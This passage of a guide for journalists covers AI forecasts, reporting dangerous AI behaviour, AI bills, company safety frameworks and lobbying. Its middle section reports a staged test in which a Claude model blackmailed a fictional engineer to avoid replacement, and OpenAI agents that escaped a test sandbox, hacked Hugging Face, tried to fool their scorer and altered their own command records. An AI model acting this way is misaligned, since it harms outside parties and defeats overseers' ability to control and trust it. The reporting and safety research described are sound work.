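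Reporters could also quote people in proportion to surveyed opinion. This would correct a real distortion, since Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence. But the reporter first has to decide whose opinion counts. Anthropic's staff, the LEAP experts and the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed all know a lot about AI, and the article would differ depending on which group the reporter used.

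Covering views in proportion to how many experts hold them also works badly for small chances of disaster. A researcher who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction thinks survival much more likely, so a reporter who counts only the outcome each expert considers most likely could leave extinction out altogether. Yet most people would want to know if their doctor saw a 10 per cent chance that a treatment would kill them.

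Expert forecasts can also become outdated within weeks. The spring LEAP survey asked how long a task AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR's time horizons. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, which was more than four-fifths of the way from the starting figure to the December forecast.

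A more demanding method is to give more weight to people whose past forecasts were accurate. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no event is:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a wrong forecast made with complete certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

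One question can't show who forecasts well, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Forecasters have overestimated AI progress as well as underestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters as a group had expected somewhat more progress that year than occurred, though its author did not think they should change their views much as a result.

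Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI. In the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, his co-author Scott Alexander wrote that "He got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions. For example, Kokotajlo predicted that American restrictions on chip exports to China would come in 2024, but they came in 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. The post was impressive, but a co-author is likely to judge it generously. Many people made predictions in 2021, and reporters are more likely to hear about the ones that came true.

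Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it has not clearly happened and many of the forecasts run for decades. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 1 per cent chance by 2030 and 20.5 per cent by 2050, and cautions that they had no record of accuracy over such long periods. Four years later, answers from the superforecasters on LEAP implied about a 40 per cent chance by 2047. The forecasters and the definitions of AGI differ, so the comparison is loose, but a reporter who had presented the earlier figure as the verdict of the world's best forecasters would have given readers too much confidence in it.

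Reporters can ask about the evidence behind a forecast even when nobody can score it yet. Epoch AI's review points out that people may expect AGI late for different reasons. One person may expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, while another expects them to rise fast but doubts that they reveal much about real work. A reporter can learn each source's reasons by asking what they expect AI to do in the next year and what result would change their mind. This takes more knowledge than counting experts or finding an opponent, and a reporter with strong opinions about AI may judge the other side's evidence more harshly. Publishing each source's reasons along with their predicted date can help readers notice this bias.

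## Reporting dangerous behaviour by AI systems

Forecasts of disaster concern the future, but some stories report that an AI system has already done something alarming. Headlines often blur four kinds of event:

- **Thought experiment:** somebody imagines what an AI system might do.
- **Staged test:** researchers build a situation to find out whether a model will misbehave in it.
- **Unplanned act during testing:** a model does something dangerous that its testers did not ask for.
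- **Harm in real use:** a product injures the people who use it, or costs them something.

Readers need to know early in a story which kind of event it describes. A thought experiment shows only what its author considers possible. A staged test shows what a model can do under conditions researchers chose, but usually not how often it would do so elsewhere.

### A drone, a blackmail test and a lawsuit

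In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulation in which a drone killed its operator. He said the drone scored points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles, and killed the operator because he sometimes stopped it from firing. After its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, he said, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. The society published a summary of the talk, and in early June news sites around the world picked up the story.

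The simulation never took place. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He still thought the outcome plausible, and he may be right, because AI systems do sometimes earn points in ways their designers never intended. But that did not justify reporting it as something that had happened. The denial came within about a day of the story spreading, so a call to the Air Force before publication would probably have caught the error.

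The blackmail story of May 2025 came from a test that Anthropic described in its report on Claude Opus 4. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Researchers gave it emails showing that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new system shared its values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs.

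The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had more options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The BBC explained this in the article, but people who saw only the headline would not have known it, or that the engineer being blackmailed was fictional.

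The 84 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often Claude would blackmail a real person. The result was still newsworthy, because nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone. A headline such as "AI blackmails fictional engineer in test that left it few options" could have conveyed both points.

Stories about harm in real use often begin with a lawsuit. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The state alleged that ChatGPT can harm its users and that the company had not made the dangers clear. A reporter covering such a case has to establish that somebody came to harm and that the product contributed to it. A saved conversation can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what the user would have done without it.

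### First reports of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a test at another company led to a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know whose model was behind it.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been measuring their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet, and had turned off some safeguards for the test. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

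Many of the first news stories used the word "rogue". In *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Cameron (2026) wrote in Scientific American that a single agent "ran amok". The German broadcaster DW published Fatimah's (2026) *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI's statement did not contain the word "rogue", so both headlines attributed a journalist's description to the company.

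In late July and August, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate how the agents behaved. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Their findings, and OpenAI's own report published the same day, changed the story considerably.

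| | Accounts in July | Findings in August |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Often described as one | About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack |
| Apparent motive | To steal the answers to the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | The unreleased model ran about 95 per cent of the agents |
| When OpenAI found out | OpenAI gave no date | About a week after the break-in |

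An "agent" in these figures is one running copy of a model, so 700 agents does not mean 700 different AI systems. The split between the two models also matters to readers, because only GPT-5.6 Sol was a public product.

The mistake about motive started with OpenAI, which wrote in July that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. An Associated Press explainer carried by NPR, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), quoted a cybersecurity researcher who compared the agent to a student who goes to the teacher's house to "steal the answer key". But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers days before the attack. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool the scorer. Greenblatt's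 summary of the findings (2026) listed finding solutions among the less common reasons, so OpenAI's July account was partly right.

The difference matters because companies use tests like this one to decide whether a model is dangerous. Stolen answers make the results of one test unreliable, but agents that learn to deceive a scorer could do the same to many tests. Reporters who had written "OpenAI said the models were looking for the answers" did not need to correct that sentence in August, unlike those who had stated the motive as fact.

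Reporters should mention the investigation's limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their remit did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so reporters should not cite their report as evidence that those safeguards were good or bad.

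Later stories still got the scale wrong. In September, Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) said that 1,200 agents had hacked Hugging Face, but that is the number that used the message board. In November, an Associated Press story described the attacker as a single OpenAI "AI agent".

Some descriptions that seem to conflict are compatible. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", while security researchers thought the attack noisy, old-school and stoppable. The methods could be ordinary even if no company's AI agents had done such a thing before. OpenAI's statement also invited security teams to apply for access to its models, so the words "unprecedented" and "state-of-the-art" in its account of the accident also helped to advertise those models.

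### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

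*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". This is an allegation, but reporters can compare it with what OpenAI has disclosed. The company's August technical report states that agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage of internal software in early July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". These facts support Bonta's claim that OpenAI had warnings, but they don't show that anyone there could have predicted an attack on another company.

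### Acting, pursuing a goal and wanting

The checklist of eighteen pitfalls advises reporters not to attribute agency to AI. That was good advice for homework-marking software that compared answers with a key. It is harder to apply to the Hugging Face attack, which led to a public argument in September after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold it as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations".

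Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports the criticism. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that "the model did not want to escape" and blamed the race between AI companies. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said that human-like language could distract from lax security. Patel replied that nobody could make sense of the agents' behaviour without words for intention and collaboration. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who had helped Patel with his research, told Axios that it was "extremely hard" to describe the incident without human-like language.

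Much of this argument runs together three claims that need different evidence.

To report that an AI system acted on its own, a reporter needs a record of what it did and good reason to think that no person was directing each step. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events when it announced the intrusion, so it could say that an AI system had broken in before anyone knew which company's system it was.

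**The system pursued a goal.** This claim needs evidence that the system kept working towards the same result when something got in its way. The agents tried several ways to fool the scorer, and some changed the records of their own commands. According to Forlini, 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22 per cent, which fits the idea that they were trying to pass tests they could not pass honestly. Their written reasoning also fits this idea, although a model's reasoning may omit some causes of its behaviour. An experiment is better evidence, because researchers can remove the supposed goal and see whether the behaviour stops.

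Reporters also have to identify an AI system's goal correctly. Cameron wrote that the agent "freed itself from confinement", which suggests that it wanted freedom. The evidence suggests that the agents left their test environment because they were trying to pass a test. "AI agents tried to hide their crimes from humans" would also be a poor description of the altered records, because Greenblatt reported that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and that their target was the automated scorer.

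**The system wanted or felt something.** "Wanted" may mean only that a system pursued a goal, but many readers will take it to mean a feeling, and there is no accepted test for feelings in an AI system. Excited messages are weak evidence of feelings, because a model trained on human writing may produce them whether or not it feels anything. One agent wrote "Sacrifice rational" before agreeing to end its own run early. A reporter can quote those words and explain that the agent gave up its chance of passing to gather information for the other agents. Patel's phrase "brave comrades" implies courage, for which there is no evidence. Gizmodo's reporter went too far in the other direction by stating as fact that AI is as unconscious as a lamp.

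In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the blogger Sean Goedecke argues that we can better predict what AI agents will do if we treat them as human-like. This is a good reason to use words such as "tried", "planned" and "cooperated" when the records support them. But it does not justify words for feelings, because a prediction can be right whether or not the system feels anything.

### Verbs and responsibility

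Refusing to use active verbs for AI can hide what happened. OpenAI's July announcement had the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline attributes no agency to AI, and readers could not learn from it that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

Some critics of human-like language also understated what the agents did. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press in July that the AI had "followed specific instructions". Axios quoted Seth as saying that agents follow their code as water runs down a slope. But the agents' instructions were to use one particular weakness in the test software, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, explained more accurately that OpenAI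 had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

Cools was right that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and a story that describes only the AI's actions leaves this out. Hawkins (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System*, wrote that an agent "took it upon itself" to attack. "Went rogue" similarly leaves out who built the system, who removed the safeguards and who was supposed to be watching, and it suggests that a safe system turned bad.

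Reporters can avoid both problems by mentioning the AI and the company in the same sentence. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) wrote that the models broke out and broke in without OpenAI employees' "direction, oversight, or, for several days, even awareness". Bonta did something similar in his lawsuit when he accused OpenAI of having "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models that fail to follow instructions" and cheat. He plainly does not think that describing the models' behaviour excuses the company.

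A reporter could write: "AI agents that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards switched off broke into another company's servers in July. OpenAI had told them to attack test software, not other companies, and took about a week to discover what they had done." The agents are the subject of "broke into" because they did it without step-by-step direction, and OpenAI is the subject of "was testing", "had told" and "took about a week to discover".

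### How much technical detail to print

A detailed account of an attack can help readers judge who was at fault, but it can also help others repeat it. Security researchers usually tell the maker of a flawed product first and publish the details once there is a fix. Hugging Face closed the gaps before outlining how the agents had got in, and advised its users to change their access tokens. OpenAI's first statement did not name the outside product whose flaw had let the models reach the internet, because its maker was still working on a fix. OpenAI named the product a week later.

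Reporters can follow the same order. Before describing a flaw, they should ask the product's maker whether a fix is available and whether customers have had time to install it. Most readers need no more detail than "a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI used internally". News stories should not include working exploit code or stolen passwords, even if they are already online, because the coverage could bring them to many more people. If a reporter is unsure about a paragraph, an independent security specialist can say whether it would save an attacker any work.

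Other details are very useful to the public and of little use to attackers, such as the dates, which safeguards were off, who noticed first and what the company had told its models to do. Forlini found that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt the company had given the agents, and OpenAI did not answer her question about it. Hugging Face, the victim, published more technical detail than OpenAI, the company responsible. Its report included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

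Companies may also withhold information for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. When a company asks a newsroom to leave something out, the reporter should ask what harm publication would do and when that danger will end. A good reason must involve harm to someone other than the company. If the company says a fix will be ready on Friday, the newsroom can usually wait until then.

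## Reporting on laws, company promises and lobbying

Stories about AI governance usually start from a document, such as a bill, a company's safety framework or a list of political donations. Reporters who rely on someone else's description of the document can easily misreport it, as happened with one American bill in autumn 2026.

### What stage a bill has reached

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming legislation". But Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* both reported that Sanders had introduced it that day.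 Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was not out yet. The sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September.

The first page of a bill's official text shows what stage the bill has reached. For example, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), an earlier Sanders bill, records that he introduced it on 25 March and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Most bills get no further than a committee. To become law, a bill has to pass both chambers in the same form, and then the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto.

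The superintelligence bill also went to the Commerce Committee and had not moved by 2 December, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. He is also due to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, which will let him hold hearings on AI but not control a bill that goes to Commerce. President Trump, who opposes this kind of regulation, could still veto the bill.

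### What the bill would forbid

Sanders and Casar used "superintelligence" in an unusually broad sense. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text published later covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. An AI that only equalled people would therefore fall under the summary's definition but not under this part of the later one. Even the later text sets a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best people.

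That same week, Trump used the word in yet another sense, saying he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A reporter who wrote that Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Trump wanted America to win it would have quoted both men correctly, but they meant different things by the word.

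The bill has separate rules for three kinds of system:

| Kind of system | How the bill identifies it | What the bill would do |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It beats human performance in most domains, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Ban it permanently |
| System with a "precursor" trait | It has any one of six listed traits, such as the capacity to deceive people or modify its own functions | Ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
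| Advanced AI | Its training took at least 10^25 computing operations | Pause development, then require companies to get a federal charter |

News stories described the middle row differently. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, called a system's ability to change its own functions a warning sign to watch for. Roll Call reported a ban on systems with such traits. The difference matters greatly to a company whose model has one of these traits, and reporters can resolve it only by reading the clause that contains the prohibition.

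The threshold in the last row also needs explaining. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that much computing, so the pause would apply to work on models of that size and above, but not to a small program that reads X-rays. But a widely shared post on the day of the announcement said that "All AI development in the United States will be paused". *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post, which had 309,000 views in that copy. Sanders's own post had 111,000. Casar later told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI.

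### Who would enforce the bill and who supports it

A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the rules. The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so the "temporary" pause could last several years. Congress would have to pay for the department, and the Senate would have to confirm its head. Lawmakers who failed to defeat the bill might therefore prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department. Reporters should ask the sponsors what would happen in that case.

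People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors' summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Reporters should replace that slogan with the penalty set out in the clause.

The bill's supporters include staff at AI companies. The Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quoted a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer said he was not speaking for his employer. A story should make that clear, because "AI company staff back ban" can easily become "AI companies back ban" in a headline.

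Some people who share the sponsors' worries do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach". Marcus had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and saw arguments for a temporary pause, but he opposed a permanent ban. A story that divided people into those for and against AI safety would wrongly count both men as opponents of it.

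### Whether the bill would criminalise today's AI

In November the libertarian magazine Reason made a more serious charge. Its article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), by Del Schlangen, points out that a single precursor trait is enough to make a system illegal under the bill. The first trait listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers. In September the bill's sponsors had said in a press release that today's models can automate research and hack. Schlangen concluded that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier companies already make.

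The argument is good because it relies on the bill's words and on statements by people who want it to pass. There is also outside evidence for the trait about research, since METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own work. Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI doesn't rebut the argument, because the ban on precursor traits is separate from the pause.

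Still, the headline is broader than the article, because "today's AI" includes chess programs and spam filters, while Schlangen's evidence concerns the most capable models. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a particular model has a given trait, and a press release is not proof. Before repeating the claim, a reporter should check when the ban would take effect and whether it exempts existing systems or safety research, and ask the sponsors whether they meant to outlaw current models. The headline's only fault is its breadth if they did, but otherwise their definition needs rewriting, which is also worth reporting.

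An accurate version would be, "A Senate bill to ban superintelligence could also outlaw the most capable AI models now in use, because it bans systems that can automate AI research."

Schlangen also reported that Casar wanted a second, narrower bill (a "skinny bill") against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, so a reporter cannot assume the new one would cover the same systems.

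### A declaration that changed no law

In a speech on the Senate floor in early December, Sanders said that "in my view AI is a national emergency" and asked Congress to act. The Newsweek headline, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), suggests that he had used a legal power. Only the president can formally declare a national emergency, which unlocks special powers, as Gioino explained in Fortune. Giella's first sentence reported Sanders's remarks correctly, so the error was in the headline. Sanders's own office had also published the speech as a declaration of a national emergency.

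Giella correctly said the bill would prohibit the development of superintelligence, but the pause and the ban on precursor traits would affect companies much sooner. Giella also dated the speech to a Tuesday, while Gioino dated it to a Wednesday. The Congressional Record, the official transcript of proceedings, would show the correct date.

### How to read a company's promise

Reporters can read a company's safety framework much like a bill. They need to know which version is in force, how it defines its terms, what it commits the company to do and who can check whether the company does it.

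OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of two levels in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a "high" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "critical" model could open new ones. The rating describes what the model could do without safeguards, not the danger that remains once they are in place. A headline such as "AI model rated critical threat" would wrongly imply that the rating is a government classification.

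At the critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards during development, not only before release. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Sanders's office quoted those three words in its September press release, along with promises by Meta and Anthropic, and complained that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to honour their promises.

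That is too sweeping, since OpenAI had slowed Astra's release to add testing. But a company can slow a release without halting development. A reporter could ask OpenAI on what date it first thought Astra might be critical, whether it had specified the safeguards by then, and whether training stopped in between.

Few outsiders can check the answers. An internal safety group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision. Outside evaluators, such as METR or Britain's AI Security Institute, can test a model before release if the company gives them access. After release, anyone can test the public version, but it lacks Astra's strongest hacking abilities, so a researcher who finds it unimpressive at hacking has not shown that the rating was wrong. European officials can also demand access.

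California's SB 53 gives reporters some help. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, can seek penalties from companies that break this law.

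Company announcements often present a new framework as an improvement, and reporters can check that only by comparing it with the old one. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to stop regardless of what its competitors did. Seven months later, Sanders's office quoted the 2023 promise without mentioning the change.

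When a company weakens a rule, it is most useful to ask whether any model it has or is training would have broken the old version. If so, the company may have changed the rule to permit that model. If not, it may have learned that the rule was impractical. Reporters should also ask who approved the change, whether anyone on the board or the safety staff objected, and what the company will now do in the situation the old rule covered. Since 2025, for instance, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. A story about the commitments in that framework should include this exception.

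### Who pays the experts in policy offices

Lawmakers rarely write definitions of AI by themselves. Their offices have few technical staff, and outside organisations offer to supply some. The non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service selects people who know about technology and pays them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Dustin Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Some worked in offices shaping AI legislation. Critics told Politico that the fellows might steer Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms. They also feared that rules such as licences for the most powerful models would suit established companies. Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI, and Moskovitz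 had invested in Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows which policies to support. Its defenders added that Congress had used fellows with outside funding for decades, many of them scientists placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

The reporting established who was paying, but not that any fellow had changed a bill to suit a funder. Proving that would take drafts, emails or a witness's account. Even without such proof, readers would want to know about the money, just as they would want to know if an oil company paid a senator's energy adviser.

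Companies pay for some of the expertise that government uses, too. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies had helped fund AI fellows whom the AAAS placed in Senate offices. Companies can also lend employees to government offices, an arrangement called a secondment, and sometimes keep paying their salaries. Other advisers work part-time and keep their business interests. For example, the White House gave David Sacks ethics waivers while he advised Trump. In 2025 the US Army swore in executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as part-time officers to advise it on technology.

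A story should give the same details about each of these people: their job, who pays their salary and what the payer wants from AI policy. For example, it could say, "The senator's AI adviser is a Horizon fellow. Her salary comes from a non-profit funded partly by Coefficient Giving, which also pays for work on catastrophic risks from AI." Calling her "a congressional aide" would hide the funder's interest, and calling her "a billionaire's operative" would claim more than the evidence shows. A clause about her funding is enough if she only explained a technical term to the reporter, but the funding belongs near the top if she drafted the definition of superintelligence.

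Disclosing a source's financial ties matters even more when the source is unnamed, because readers cannot look the person up. A reporter can protect a source's identity and still write "an aide whose salary an AI company helps to pay". If the source refuses any such description, the reporter should look for someone else to confirm the information.

### Political money and a disputed news site

Donors who cannot place an adviser in an elected official's office can try to get someone else elected. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million and supports politicians who favour light regulation of AI. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its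 first targets was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

Critics often call Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC. OpenAI says that it has not funded the group and that donations from its president, Greg Brockman, are personal. Reporters can include both the donations and the denial by calling the group "a super PAC funded partly by OpenAI's president, though not, the company says, by OpenAI". They would need evidence that the company funded or directed the group to call it OpenAI's own. Anthropic's donation is simpler to describe because the company itself gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger AI rules.

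The advertisements can be misleading about their purpose. Leading the Future works through affiliated groups with other names, and an advertisement against a candidate who supports AI regulation need not mention AI. A local reporter who covers only the advertisement's accusation will miss why the group paid for it. Super PACs must report their donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes the reports, though sometimes only after the vote.

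In April 2026 a report said that a news site was using automated reporters and was connected to the super PAC Leading the Future. Newsrooms that repeat the story should include the denials of that connection. They should also look for separate evidence for the claims that software wrote the articles, that somebody linked to the super PAC ran the site, and that the super PAC paid for it. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so asking the supposed reporter for a phone call is a better test of a byline. If the site and the super PAC shared a consultant, that would show a connection but not who gave the orders. Payment records may not help much either, because a super PAC's filings usually name the consulting firm it paid but not whom that firm paid.

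The story would matter even if the super PAC had no connection to the site, because people who answer questions from a news site assume that a journalist is asking. If no journalist is, they should know this, and also who will receive their answers.

### Between the technology and politics desks

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, which was rated "critical", and Sanders's office issued a press release quoting OpenAI's promise to halt development. In most newsrooms, the model's release was a story for the technology desk and the press release was one for the politics desk. A technology reporter might not have seen the press release, and a politics reporter might not have known that "critical" was the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt.

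The division between desks causes trouble with bills as well. To check Reason's claim, a newsroom needs someone who can read a criminal prohibition closely and someone who knows whether current models can automate research. Campaign finance reporters know how to follow money through a super PAC but may not recognise the AI bill that made a candidate a target. Each desk can also assume the other is covering the story.

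A large newsroom can put a technology reporter and a politics reporter on the same story, with one editor responsible for both. Part of the editor's job is to keep each reporter from relying on the other's understanding, so the politics reporter should be able to explain the rating and the technology reporter should have read the bill. A permanent AI team can build up this knowledge, but it may lose touch with the congressional staff and campaign workers politics reporters see every day. Shared editors avoid that problem if they have the authority to assign people from both desks.

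Smaller newsrooms can instead keep one file of the AI bills, frameworks and donations they have covered, with dates and links to each version, so that whoever writes the next story can start from the documents. Before publication, a colleague from the other desk can read the paragraph that explains the bill or the rating. This check takes a few minutes and would probably have caught the mistaken use of "introduced" on 3 September.

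## Who trains and pays AI reporters

Most reporters have never had time to acquire the knowledge needed to compare two benchmark scores or read a ban on AI "precursor" traits. In early 2025 Shakeel Hashim estimated that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 covered it part-time. His employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, trains AI reporters, so it has an interest in showing that there are too few.

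The number has probably grown since. Tarbell's annual class rose from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. In a November 2025 review for possible donors, included in *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in Manifund's database of AI safety grants, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that there was more technology reporting every day and that he was unsure the field needed more investment. But more AI stories do not necessarily mean more specialists, since an editor can assign them to whoever is free.

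### What a specialist can do

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, has given interviews to several Tarbell-trained reporters. In a comment that Manifund reproduces, he said they were often less experienced than their colleagues but had read the research paper before they called. They asked about the limits of the work, and their articles had far fewer factual errors than he was used to. Hobbhahn wrote this while recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, so he is not a neutral source, and his comparison covers only reporters who had contacted him.

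Still, the skills he describes would have prevented several recent mistakes, including the mismatched comparison of ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra and the exaggerated delay to the "AI 2027" forecast.

Specialist AI reporters have weaknesses too. They talk to the same few hundred researchers every week and may come to share their assumptions. A courts reporter who knows nothing about AI will read California's complaint against OpenAI better than most AI reporters would.

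Newsrooms that cannot hire a specialist can train the staff they have. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that pays for reporting, has run an AI Accountability Network since 2022, which funds investigations of how governments and companies use AI. It also offers a course, the AI Spotlight Series, for reporters and editors, including those who don't specialise in AI. Karen Hao, who trained as an engineer, helped design it. The center emphasises present uses of AI, while Tarbell emphasises increasingly advanced systems, so an editor's choice of trainer partly determines which subjects the newsroom covers.

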